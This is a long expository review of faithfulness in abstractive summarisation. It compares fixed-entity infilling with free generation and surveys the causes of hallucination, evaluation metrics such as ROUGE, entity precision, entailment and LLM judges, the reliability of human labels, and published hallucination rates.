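# Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarisation: Fixed Entities and Infilling Compared with Free Generation

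## What makes a summary faithful

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to turn a document into a shorter text that keeps its main content. An extractive summariser selects sentences or phrases from the document and joins them together. An abstractive summariser writes new sentences, so it can rephrase the document and merge several passages into one. Most abstractive summarisers of the past decade are neural networks that learn from large collections of documents paired with human-written summaries, called reference summaries. Their output usually reads well, but some of it contains names, numbers or events that the document does not support. Researchers call this unsupported content hallucination.

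How much a summariser learns to rewrite depends on its training data. Two English news datasets dominate the research: CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries are bullet-point highlights, and XSum, which pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. In *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, King, Shen and colleagues (2022) found that 17% of the words in CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 50% in XSum's, so a model trained on XSum has to produce many words that it cannot copy.

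### How a model writes a summary

The usual design is a sequence-to-sequence model. One part of the network, the encoder, converts the document into numerical representations. Another part, the decoder, produces the summary one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, give the standard formulation. Call the source document x, the summary y, its token at step t y_t, and the tokens before that step y_<t. Then

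`p(y | x) = product over t of p(y_t | y_<t, x)`

At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A search procedure, usually beam search, looks for a summary whose token probabilities have a high product. Beam search keeps a handful of promising partial summaries and extends each of them. A large language model with the document in its prompt works the same way, with x as the earlier part of the text that the model continues.

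This formula does not require y_t to be supported by x. The model conditions on the document, but training determines how much the document shifts the probabilities, and every token in the vocabulary remains available at every step. If an unsupported token has probability 0.6 and a supported one 0.3, the search will tend to choose the unsupported one. Training does not add the missing requirement, because it raises the probability of whatever tokens the reference summaries contain, supported or not. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) points out that this objective does not necessarily reward faithfulness, and a summary inconsistent with its source can still have a fairly high likelihood.

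### Faithful to the source, true of the world

A summary is faithful when every claim in it appears in the source document or follows from it. It is factual when its claims are true, whether or not the source contains them. Summaries often have both properties, since most news articles are largely accurate, but they can have one without the other.

*Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2022) gives an example of content that is factual but unfaithful. A BBC article describes a plan to distribute 120,000 additional asylum seekers among EU countries and quotes a "Mr Juncker" addressing the European Parliament, without giving his first name or office. BART, a leading pretrained summariser of the time, produced a sentence that opens with "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Cao and his co-authors judged that the surname follows from the article. The first name and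 title do not, but outside references show that both are correct.

For the opposite case, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street in London. Asked where Holmes lives, a model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. This is true of the real world but contradicts the passage. The answer "221B Baker Street" would have been faithful to the passage, but false as a claim about a real resident of London. Similarly, if a news article misprints a death toll, a faithful summary repeats the misprint.

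Researchers disagree about whether a summariser should be free to add true information that is not in the source. Maynez and colleagues argue that it should, because people draw on background knowledge when they write summaries, and a reader who has never heard of Juncker is helped by seeing his title. But the same process also produces false additions that look just as plausible. When BART summarised an article on the anniversary of a siege in Sydney, it placed the siege at "the Waverley cafe"; Cao and colleagues found that it happened at the Lindt Cafe. A reader who has only the source article cannot tell whether either addition is true. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts any fact that the source does not entail as a hallucination in content-grounded tasks such as summarisation, even if the fact is correct.

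That strict standard is easier to apply, and it is sensible for testing whether a summariser sticks to its source. But it somewhat favours systems that can use only names from the article, since they get full credit for leaving out Juncker's title even where a reader would have liked to have it.

Whether a statement "follows from" the source can also be unclear. In one article that Cao and colleagues examined, a wedding takes place in "Mazan, Provence", and in the summary the couple marry in France. The annotators classed "France" as a factual hallucination because the article does not name the country, but many readers would call it an inference.

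Terminology varies between papers in this field, so anyone comparing them has to check how each one uses its terms. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, use "factuality" for agreement with the article, which is faithfulness in the sense above. King and colleagues write "consistent" and avoid "factual" altogether. In *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), an "extrinsic" hallucination is one without grounding in the model's training data, which differs from the term's older meaning in summarisation. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) links such shifts to language models moving from specific tasks to open-ended generation. Evaluation practice has changed less than the terminology. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 human evaluations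 of hallucination, 31 of them on summarisation, and found that faithfulness to the input was by far the most common criterion, while only seven papers checked output against outside knowledge.

### Kinds of error

Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misrepresent material from the source, and extrinsic ones, which add material that the source does not contain. Errors can also be classified by which part of the sentence is wrong. An entity is a named person, place, organisation or thing, a date or a number (in health texts also a food or a condition). An entity error introduces an entity that the source does not support, while a relation error misstates how entities in the source are related.

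An invented article might read, "The charity Openbook bought the Marlow Street library from the council in March for £2 million. It will reopen the building as a youth centre."

| Kind | Invented summary sentence | What is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Openbook bought a youth centre in March. | The words are the article's, but the building was a library when the charity bought it. |
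| Extrinsic hallucination | The council sold the library to cover a budget deficit. | The article contains nothing about a deficit. |
| Entity error | Shelfwise bought the library from the council. | No Shelfwise occurs in the article. |
| Relation error | The council bought the library from Openbook. | Both parties are in the article, with their roles reversed. |

The labels overlap. The Shelfwise sentence is both an extrinsic hallucination and an entity error, and the sentence that reverses the sale is both an intrinsic hallucination and a relation error.

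Pagnoni and colleagues instead use grammar to distinguish entity errors from relation errors. Their sample article reports that the US regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have since started. In their scheme, a summary saying the FDA "rejected" the Ebola vaccine has a relation error, because the verb is wrong. A summary saying the FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine has an entity error, because the verb has the wrong object. They also class reversed roles, like the council's, as entity errors. But a method that restricts a summary to the source's own entities would exclude Shelfwise and still allow the COVID-19 vaccine, which is in the article. Under the definition used here, both vaccine sentences therefore contain relation errors.

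A summary can contain more than one error even when every name, number and date in it comes from the source. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In the source text, Neil Armstrong is 38, Buzz Aldrin is 39, and Apollo 11 lifts off on July 16, 1969 and lands on the Moon four days later. The summary makes both men 39 and dates the landing to July 16.

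### Where hallucinations come from

One explanation for unfaithful summaries is that models are trained on reference summaries containing details that are missing from the source, and so learn to add such details themselves. In XSum, the reference summary is the introductory sentence that a journalist wrote for an article, and the source document is the rest of the text. The introductory sentence often gives full names, titles and places, so the rest of the article can use a shorter form such as "Mr Juncker". When Maynez and colleagues had annotators check 500 of these reference summaries, 76.9% contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as hallucinated. Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, found that 59.9% of the location entities in XSum's references are absent from the source.

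King and colleagues examined how unsupported details in reference summaries affect a model's output. Their example is an article about the football club Cheltenham Town signing a player called Graham from Hibernian. The reference summary gives his first name as Brian, calls him a striker and describes the deal as a free transfer, but the article supports none of these details. BART's summary begins almost identically but gets all three details wrong, naming him Scott, calling him a midfielder and saying he arrived on loan until the end of the season.

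To see why, treat the player's position as a field that a summary can fill or leave out. Under a simplifying assumption (that the likelihood of the best summary containing a given value rises with the probability of that value), a model that maximises likelihood will fill the field whenever

`p(best guess | x) > p(field left out | x)`

In a sample of 43 XSum summaries of player signings, only about 12% left out the player's position. A model trained on such data is therefore unlikely to omit it. If "midfielder" has a probability of, say, 0.3, the model is more likely to write that than to leave the position out, even though the guess will be wrong 70% of the time and omitting the position would be safe.

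If this account is right, the model should overproduce values that are common in training, and it does. The distribution of positions in BART's summaries is more sharply peaked than in the training data, and common phrases in general are over-represented. King and his co-authors still present the argument as a conjecture and add that hallucination is probably more complex than this. By their count on a small sample, 17.78% of the words in XSum's references lack support, against only 1.57% in CNN/DailyMail's. Yet BART trained on CNN/DailyMail still made an error in 27% of the summaries that Pagnoni and colleagues examined. Cleaner references would presumably reduce errors a lot, but they would not eliminate them.

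Another explanation is that the model falls back on word sequences that training has made likely, whatever the article contains. To test this, Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, compared the next-token probabilities of a BART summariser given the full document with those of the same summariser given no document and those of a plain language model. For 17.6% of the tokens in the summariser's XSum summaries, all three nearly agreed. About half of these were prepositions and determiners, which would not be expected to depend on the article. Others were parts of names, such as "Khan", which the model produced after "Sadiq" with or without an article about him. More than two-thirds of the tokens did depend on the source, so this explanation does not apply to most of the text.

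Familiar continuations cause errors when they do not match the source. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) describes summarisers that added first names missing from the source and sometimes restored a person's original name when the input had a different one. Larger models still have this problem. *PRISM* (2026) reports that when the input contradicts what a language model has memorised, the memorised version can cause the answer to depart from the evidence provided.

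van der Poel and colleagues propose that the fallback happens when the model is uncertain. They measured entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many possible next tokens, and found that it averaged 3.1 at the first token of a hallucination in BART's case, against 2.4 at supported tokens. That is a correlation. Their attempt to act on it, by penalising generically likely tokens whenever entropy was high, left BART's automatic faithfulness scores almost unchanged, with one slightly up and another slightly down. Uncertainty looks like a useful warning sign, and the case for it as the cause is thinner.

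Finally, a model can misread the source. Imitating bad references cannot explain all intrinsic errors, because Maynez and colleagues found them in 7.4% of the reference summaries and in 17% to 20% of those by the four systems they tested, a statistically significant gap. The pointer-generator network, one of the four, can copy words directly from the article, and it had the fewest summaries with extrinsic hallucinations. Copying evidently did not help it combine those words correctly, since it also had the most summaries with intrinsic hallucinations, though its intrinsic rate did not differ significantly from the other systems'.

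As models have improved, misreading the source seems to have become a more common error than adding outside facts. Ravichander and colleagues sampled errors from summaries by the stronger language models in their test, which were of the GPT-4 generation, and traced 83% to mishandling of the source and 17% to the addition of an outside fact. These models were instructed to summarise CNN/DailyMail articles, so the contrast with XSum reflects differences in the data as well as in the models.

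King and colleagues found similar errors even after they built a decoder that blocks tokens without apparent support in the source. They examined 20 of the faulty descriptions of scientific concepts that it still produced. In about a fifth of them, a paraphrase had changed the meaning. For example, a model with a long history of use for some purpose became the model of choice for it. In another fifth, the system had treated two different entities as one.

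### Fixing the entities first

All of these explanations concern free generation, in which a model writes the whole summary token by token. The alternative is to fix some of the text beforehand. A template leaves slots, or placeholders, in a text for entities or values to fill later. Dong and colleagues, for instance, had one model write a summary, masked its entities to leave a "skeleton summary", and had a second model fill the gaps. Infilling instead keeps the given pieces in place and has a model generate the missing text between them. Suppose a program picks "Juncker", "European Parliament" and "120,000" out of the article as fixed tokens. The model must leave these unchanged and write only the connecting text, which expresses how the entities are related. "Jean-Claude" is not in the article, so it cannot be one of the fixed tokens, but the model could still add it in the connecting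 text. The connecting text is still generated from a product of conditional probabilities like the one above, now also conditioned on the fixed tokens, and its wording determines whether the summary has Juncker proposing the 120,000 places or opposing them. The question is how much faithfulness a summariser gains when its entities are guaranteed to come from the source but its relations are not, and how much fluency, diversity and coverage it loses in exchange.

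## How faithfulness is measured

Researchers need measures that detect false relations as well as unsupported names, but several standard measures do not detect both. In an invented example, a source says "Acme bought Birch in 2019 for $3 million", and a summariser writes "Birch bought Acme in 2019 for $3 million". Both companies, the year and the price come from the source, but the summary is false because it swaps the buyer and the company it bought.

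### Word overlap

ROUGE, which compares a summariser's output with a reference summary, was for a long time the default score. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the matches by the size of the output gives precision, and dividing them by the size of the reference gives recall. Papers often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two.

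Suppose the reference repeats the source sentence about Acme word for word. The reference and the false summary contain the same eight words (counting "$3" as one), so the false summary gets a ROUGE-1 of 100%. Four of its seven adjacent word pairs match, giving a ROUGE-2 of 57%. The longest sequence of words shared in the same order, "bought in 2019 for $3 million", has six words, giving a ROUGE-L of 75%. A faithful paraphrase, "Acme paid $3 million for Birch in 2019", scores lower on all three measures, with 88%, 43% and 50% respectively.

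Real summaries can also score well on ROUGE while getting facts wrong. One article that Maynez and colleagues used reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. In the pointer-generator network's summary, he is "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and has already been elected. The summary's ROUGE-1 score was 45.7, against an average of 30.0 for that system. Over the whole study, the rank correlation between ROUGE and human judgments of faithfulness was between 0.16 and 0.20, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relationship. BERTScore, which compares words by the similarity of their numerical representations and so gives some credit for synonyms, did no better, at 0.19.

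One problem is that neither score compares the summary with the source. If a reference contains unsupported details, as most XSum references do, a summary scores higher for including them. ROUGE is still somewhat useful for checking whether a summary covers what a person would have covered.

### Entity precision and hallucination risk

Entity precision compares the summary with the source directly. A named-entity recogniser, which is a program that finds names, dates and quantities, lists the entities in each text. If N(y) is the number of entities in the summary y, and N(y ∩ x) is the number of those that also occur in the source x, then

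`entity precision = N(y ∩ x) / N(y)`

The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives this formula with a lenient matching rule, under which a multi-word entity counts as a match if any part of it is in the source. "Scott Graham", BART's mistaken name for the footballer in the Cheltenham article, would count as supported because the article contains "Graham".

Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, use the complement of this score, as a percentage. For a document d and a summary s, the named-entity hallucination risk is

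`NEHR(d, s) = (1 − |entities in both d and s| / |entities in s|) × 100`

The Acme summary has four entities (Birch, Acme, 2019 and $3 million), and all four are in the source, so its entity precision is 4 out of 4 and its hallucination risk is 0%. "Acme sold Birch in 2019 for $3 million" and "Acme never bought Birch in 2019 for $3 million" would get the same scores, because verbs and negations are not entities. Both measures also miss invented content that has no name or number, such as the budget deficit in the library example. A summary whose only entity is one correct name gets a perfect score, so some papers also report entity recall.

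The risk score is based on the assumption that an entity missing from the source is probably a hallucination. To test this, Akani and colleagues generated 77 summaries for each CNN/DailyMail article by varying how BART picks its next token, and kept the one with the highest ROUGE. From the kept summaries that contained both matching and non-matching entities, they drew 50 at random. They then took 145 entities from these 50 that matched the source exactly and 145 that did not. Three annotators judged whether the summary used each entity correctly, and the majority decided. Agreement between each pair of annotators was at least 0.63 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

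More than half of the 145 non-matching entities were variants of something in the source, such as a date in another format. Of those that were truly absent, 71% were hallucinations, and the annotators could infer the other 29% from the article, as "USA" follows from "New York". So the assumption holds up fairly well. But the summaries also misused 10% of the entities that were in the source, which the risk score cannot detect. The percentages imply about 23 misused source entities and about 42 hallucinated ones, so the score would have missed roughly a third of the faulty entities. The share is probably higher in ordinary output, because the sampling deliberately over-represented entities without a match. With standard beam search, BART's average risk on this dataset was only 0.5%.

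This blind spot matters most for systems that choose their entities in advance. Suppose a program copies k entities from the source, and the model adds m more in the connecting text, u of them unsupported. Entity precision is then (k + m − u) / (k + m). If u is zero, the score is 1 even if the connecting text makes false claims about the entities. A free generator scores high only if it has learned in training to keep to the names in the source, whereas a system with fixed source entities gets most of its score by design. High entity precision alone therefore doesn't show that such a system is more faithful than a free generator.

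Papers on entity-guided systems often rely on scores of this kind. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) describes a model that copies entity spans from the source, and reports an average gain of 2.28 points in entity-level consistency. *Entity-driven Fact-aware Abstractive Summarization of Biomedical Literature* (2022) gives the summariser a chain of named entities along with the article and uses entity precision to measure hallucination. Reducing unsupported names is useful, but these scores don't measure whether the summaries state the relations between entities correctly.

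Akani and colleagues show on a small scale how far the score and human judgment can diverge when a system selects for the score. They picked the lowest-risk summary for each XSum article from a large sample, which cut the average risk from 27.7% with beam search to 6.9%, a fall of three-quarters. Two annotators then checked the summaries of ten articles. After they settled their disagreements, the share of wrongly used entities had fallen from 51% to 38%, or by about a quarter. Before that discussion, one annotator had found a gain of ten points and the other none. Ten articles are too few to establish the size of the difference, but it is in the expected direction.

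Some evidence also favours counting entities. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) reports on a competition to turn consultations into clinical notes. The competition ranked submissions by Concept F1, which compares the keywords and entities in each note with those in a reference note written by a language model. Across 21 submissions, Concept F1 had a rank correlation of 0.91 with faithfulness ratings from a separate language-model judge. The paper's own entry was trained with an F1 reward, and its notes still had very few hallucinations.

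I expect a strong correlation there, since a better model tends to get both the concepts and the relations right. The correlation is weaker evidence about a system that gets its entities from a separate program, because correct entities are then little indication of how well the model has represented the source.

### Relation triples

A more direct approach is to extract relations from both texts as (subject, relation, object) triples and count how many of the summary's triples are also among the source's. If the source yields (Acme, bought, Birch) and the summary yields (Birch, bought, Acme), the triples do not match, so the method detects the error.

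Open-ended triple extraction can produce different triples for the same fact when the wording differs. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) gives the example of "Obama was born in Hawaii", which yields (Obama, born in, Hawaii), while a sentence calling Hawaii Obama's birthplace yields a different triple. Mapping both onto a fixed list of relation types solves this, but only for relations on the list. When Maynez and colleagues tried open-ended triples on XSum, every system scored poorly and the differences between systems were not significant.

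### Entailment and trained classifiers

Entailment measures treat faithfulness as a problem in natural language inference (NLI). An NLI classifier takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. When the first text is the source and the second is its summary, a faithful summary should receive a high probability of entailment. Because the classifier's input preserves word order, it can be trained to detect that "Acme bought Birch" does not entail "Birch bought Acme", though not all training will achieve this.

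Maynez and colleagues trained an entailment classifier on pairs of single sentences and applied it to articles and their summaries. Its correlation with human faithfulness judgments was 0.43, more than twice that of ROUGE. SummaC, a later method, addresses the mismatch between training on sentences and testing on documents by scoring each summary sentence against each source sentence and combining the scores.

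However, a summariser can get a high entailment score by copying. Any document entails its own first sentence, so a system that outputs only that sentence gets a near-perfect score. This also affects infilling, because a system that fixes long spans of source text and writes little between them will tend to score well even if it selects those spans poorly. For this reason, Maynez and colleagues recommend pairing entailment with a reference-based score such as ROUGE.

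Other classifiers learn from examples of summarisation errors. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, created FactCC, which learns from errors that simple rules insert into source sentences. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) describes how a program makes the training examples, starting with a random sentence from a document. The program translates the sentence into another language and back to get a reworded version, which it labels "consistent". To get an "inconsistent" version, it negates the sentence or swaps one of its entities, numbers or pronouns for another. FactCC trains on these labels and also learns to mark the supporting passage in the source and the faulty words in the summary.

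A single entity swap would turn "Acme bought Birch" into "Birch bought Birch". Reversing the roles to get "Birch bought Acme" takes two swaps, so FactCC's training data include similar errors but not this one. The survey also reports that FactCC fails on highly abstractive summaries, which is understandable because its training sentences stay close to the source's wording. Newer detectors use more varied data. MiniCheck, for example, is trained on errors written by a large language model.

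### Question answering

Question-answering measures use two models. One picks possible answers, such as names, from the summary and writes a question for each. The other answers the questions from the source, and the score is the share of answers that agree. For the Acme summary, the question "Who bought Acme?" has the answer "Birch", which the source does not support, so this question should expose the error. Questions about the year and the price would still produce matching answers, so the false summary would get a perfect score if only those questions were generated.

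In tests by Maynez and colleagues, question answering was the weakest measure, with a correlation of 0.04 with human judgements of faithfulness. One summary attributed the collapse of a coal mine to the loss of a coal mine. The measure missed this error because the generated question was about the type of mine that had collapsed, and the article gave the same answer as the summary, "coal". The question generator also tended to include hallucinated details in its questions. Later versions, such as QuestEval, generate questions from both the summary and the source, so they also test whether the summary covers the source.

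### Language models as judges

Current evaluations mostly use a large language model as the judge, or a small detector trained for the purpose. Some judges read the whole summary and return a verdict. Others split it into individual claims and check each one. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the usual formula for the second approach:

`faithfulness = number of supported claims / number of claims`

The score depends on how the judge splits the summary into claims. If it splits the Acme summary into "Birch bought Acme", "the deal took place in 2019" and "the price was $3 million", two of the three claims are true and the score is 0.67. If it instead uses "Birch bought Acme in 2019" and "Birch bought Acme for $3 million", both claims are false and the score is 0.

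The judge's instructions also matter. *HalluScan* lets its judge use general knowledge alongside the given context, which mixes factuality with faithfulness. The judge could therefore accept Juncker's title even though the article does not mention it. The clinical-notes competition kept closer to the source and separated hallucinated claims from contradicted ones, roughly the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic errors.

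### How well automatic measures agree with people

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 automatic metrics and several language-model judges with human ratings on seven datasets. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings of accuracy for some of these metrics and judges. The judge in the last row is a majority vote of three open models.

| Measure | SummEval (news) | QAGS-XSum | QAGS-CNN/DailyMail | Scientific papers |
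| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-L | 0.55 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| BERTScore | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| SummaC (entailment) | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| QuestEval (questions) | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Language-model judges | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The two QAGS columns are a harder test than SummEval. SummEval covers 23 summarisers of very different quality, so a metric can do well there by telling weak systems from strong ones. Each QAGS set contains the output of a single system, and on the XSum set the overlap scores do not distinguish that system's accurate summaries from its inaccurate ones.

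The judges did worse than SummaC on scientific papers, which averaged about 27,000 words by the paper's count. But that dataset has only 17 documents, and the judges were small models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The result does not show that today's strongest models have the same weakness.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested hallucination detectors on four sets of human-labelled summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on hallucinated ones, so random guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o judging whole summaries had the highest average across the four sets, at 77.4%. A version of MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters averaged 73.5%.

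Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built the hardest of the four sets, *FaithBench*, and found that most detectors scored close to 50% on it. They chose articles on which popular detectors disagreed, so this figure understates how well detectors do on ordinary summaries. FaithJudge, a method that shows the judge human annotations of other summaries of the same article, raised the best score on this set from 68.8% to 84%.

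Entailment scores are still used, with mixed results. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared them with human ratings of 51 summaries of clinical trials and found a correlation of 0.30 for the best of three versions. Agreement was weakest on unsupported claims, the errors that are most important for such a score to detect.

*Verify with Caution* (2025) found that factuality metrics misestimate accuracy by different amounts for different systems. A metric with modest accuracy could still rank systems correctly if it made the same mistakes on all of them. Because the errors vary, they might account for the gap when a fixed-entity system beats a free generator by a few points on an automatic score.

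### How reliable human labels are

All of these comparisons treat human judgment as the standard, but researchers collect it in different ways. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes two conventions that are often used side by side. In SummEval, three experts rate consistency from 1 to 5, and a summary counts as faithful only if all three give it a 5. In the CNN/DailyMail part of QAGS, three annotators label each sentence, and a sentence passes if two of them accept it. One annotator's doubt is therefore enough to fail a summary in SummEval but not a sentence in QAGS.

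Annotators also often disagree. *TofuEval* (2024), a benchmark of dialogue summaries, reports kappas of 0.42 and 0.34 for factual consistency on its two sources, before its creators reviewed the labels. Bao and colleagues recruited mostly specialists in hallucination detection, yet first-round agreement was sometimes as low as 0 by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. After discussion, agreement reached 0.75 for the clear cases and 0.58 when a "questionable" category was included.

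Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for faulty labels in 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Language models narrowed these down to 344 suspicious cases, which annotators inspected. The annotators agreed on only 52.4% of these cases in the first round. Overall, 6.7% of the 1,749 examples had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous, for instance because a claim gave a person's full name and the document did not. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth among nine models.

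Atasoy and colleagues re-examined cases in which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original label did not all agree. Where both models opposed the label, two adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on QAGS and 87% on SummEval. The adjudicators had first read the models' explanations, with no matching defence of the original labels, so these percentages probably overstate how often the models were right. Still, some of the apparent errors by model judges are evidently labelling errors in the benchmark.

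### Averaging bias

Annotators may also apply a looser standard than the definition of faithfulness, under which one unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. If each sentence is scored 1 if faithful and 0 if not, the summary's label should be the minimum of these scores. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, asked whether human labels are closer to the mean. A three-sentence summary with the Acme reversal in one sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67, and an annotator judging by overall impression might well pass it.

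Most benchmarks have only one label per summary, so the researchers had five open-weight language models judge each summary sentence separately in four benchmarks. They excluded one-sentence summaries, for which the minimum and mean sentence scores are the same. For each judge, they calculated how strongly the human labels correlated with the minimum and with the mean.

Mistakes by the judges could distort this comparison, because one wrongly flagged sentence sets the minimum to 0 but lowers the mean only a little. A judge that wrongly flags 10% of faithful sentences would give a minimum of 0 to about a third of fully faithful four-sentence summaries. Zhang and colleagues proved that if annotators follow the strict rule, the minimum still correlates better than the mean as long as the judge's error rate is below a threshold. An annotator labelled sentences from 100 summaries by hand to check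 this condition, and every judge's estimated error rate was below the threshold for every benchmark.

The table shows the correlations for the most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, followed by the results for all five. The last two columns come from a further check of summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence. An annotator reviewed the flagged sentences in up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark.

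| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Judges for which the mean did better | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
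| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

HaluEval provides the strongest evidence, with 20,000 summaries and narrow margins of error, although some of its confirmed errors are stray website text such as navigation links. AggreFact-Other is less reliable than its row in the table suggests. It includes claims and answers to questions as well as summaries, and the annotator set aside 54% of its hand-labelled sentences because they were fragments or unclear. According to the remaining labels, only 4% of its texts contain both faithful and unfaithful sentences, and only those texts can distinguish the minimum from the mean.

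On the other two benchmarks, the gaps are too small to be conclusive. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the mean's advantage was only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels followed an averaging rule. The bias looks real, but its size outside HaluEval is uncertain.

If labels contain this bias, a metric can agree better with human ratings by being equally lenient. The bias also complicates any comparison between fixed entities and free generation. Annotators who average over the whole summary would tend to let a reversed relation pass, because it is a local error in an otherwise accurate text, while an unfamiliar name may be easier to spot. Human ratings could then understate the errors that remain after the entities are fixed.

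Short summaries do not avoid the problem entirely. In the Acme sentence, for example, two of the three claims are true. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis within single sentences, using human labels for each sentence and judgments of the smaller claims inside it. The mean again correlated better for every judge and dataset.

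## How often and where freely generated summaries go wrong

Published hallucination rates for freely generated summaries range from under 1% to over 90%. Newer models account for part of that range, but much of it comes from differences in the articles, the definition of an error and the judge. Showing that a template system makes fewer errors therefore requires a freely generated baseline from the same test.

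### The 2020 study of XSum summaries

The usual historical reference point is the human evaluation by Maynez and colleagues. They drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, the reference and one from each of four summarisers. Two of the summarisers were the pointer-generator network and a convolutional network. The other two were transformers, the architecture that today's language models use. One transformer was trained only on XSum, while the other, BERTS2S, started from the weights of the pretrained language model BERT.

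Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries alongside its article, highlighted unsupported words and labelled each highlight as intrinsic or extrinsic. They were told to ignore every other aspect of quality. Depending on the system, between 73.1% (BERTS2S) and 79.3% (the other transformer) of summaries contained at least one word that all three marked as hallucinated. Extrinsic hallucinations were far more common than intrinsic ones, occurring in 63% to 72% of summaries.

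This count is conservative because all three annotators had to agree. It implies that about 1,530 of the systems' 2,000 summaries (77%) contained a hallucination, but 1,869 (93%) went on to a second round of checks because they had been marked with one, presumably by at least one annotator. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, reuse the same summaries with word-level labels, and by those labels 91% contain a hallucination. The rate therefore depends on how researchers combine the annotators' marks.

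In the second round, annotators could use Wikipedia and Google to check whether the unfaithful summaries were true. All three annotators judged only 7.8% of BERTS2S's summaries to be unfaithful but true, and the other systems had fewer. Here the unanimity rule lowers the figure, since a summary on which the annotators disagreed does not count as true. Even so, most of the added material was evidently wrong rather than helpful background.

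Maynez and colleagues made free generation somewhat more faithful without a template by using an entailment classifier to pick one of the four systems' summaries for each article. The share of faithful summaries rose to 31.5%, from 26.9% for BERTS2S alone. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, partly because the classifier often selected summaries from weaker systems. A template system that beats free generation by only a few points should also be compared with this kind of reranking.

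These rates are out of date, because the models were small by current standards and were trained to imitate BBC introductions that were themselves mostly unfaithful to the articles.

### Rates for large language models

The most widely cited current hallucination rates come from Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Vectara gives each model a set of articles, asks for a summary of each that uses only the article's text, and scores the summaries with its own detector, HHEM. A summary that scores below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 counts as a hallucination.

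On Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* of August 2025, the top models had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.1%. The leaderboard's original dataset had about 1,000 articles, with a median length of 217 words. According to Bao and colleagues, more than a quarter of them came from the XSum sample that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the leaderboard used an automatic detector, HHEM, instead of three trained annotators, and the newer models were not imitating BBC introductions. But even if HHEM had missed nine out of ten errors, the best models' rate would be only about 10%, so there has been real progress since 2020.

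So many models had hallucination rates close to zero that Vectara's leaderboard could no longer separate them. In late 2025, the company replaced the dataset with more than 7,700 articles from fields such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens. It classes about half as high-complexity, such as a technical manual describing how a processor's input pins determine its boot mode.

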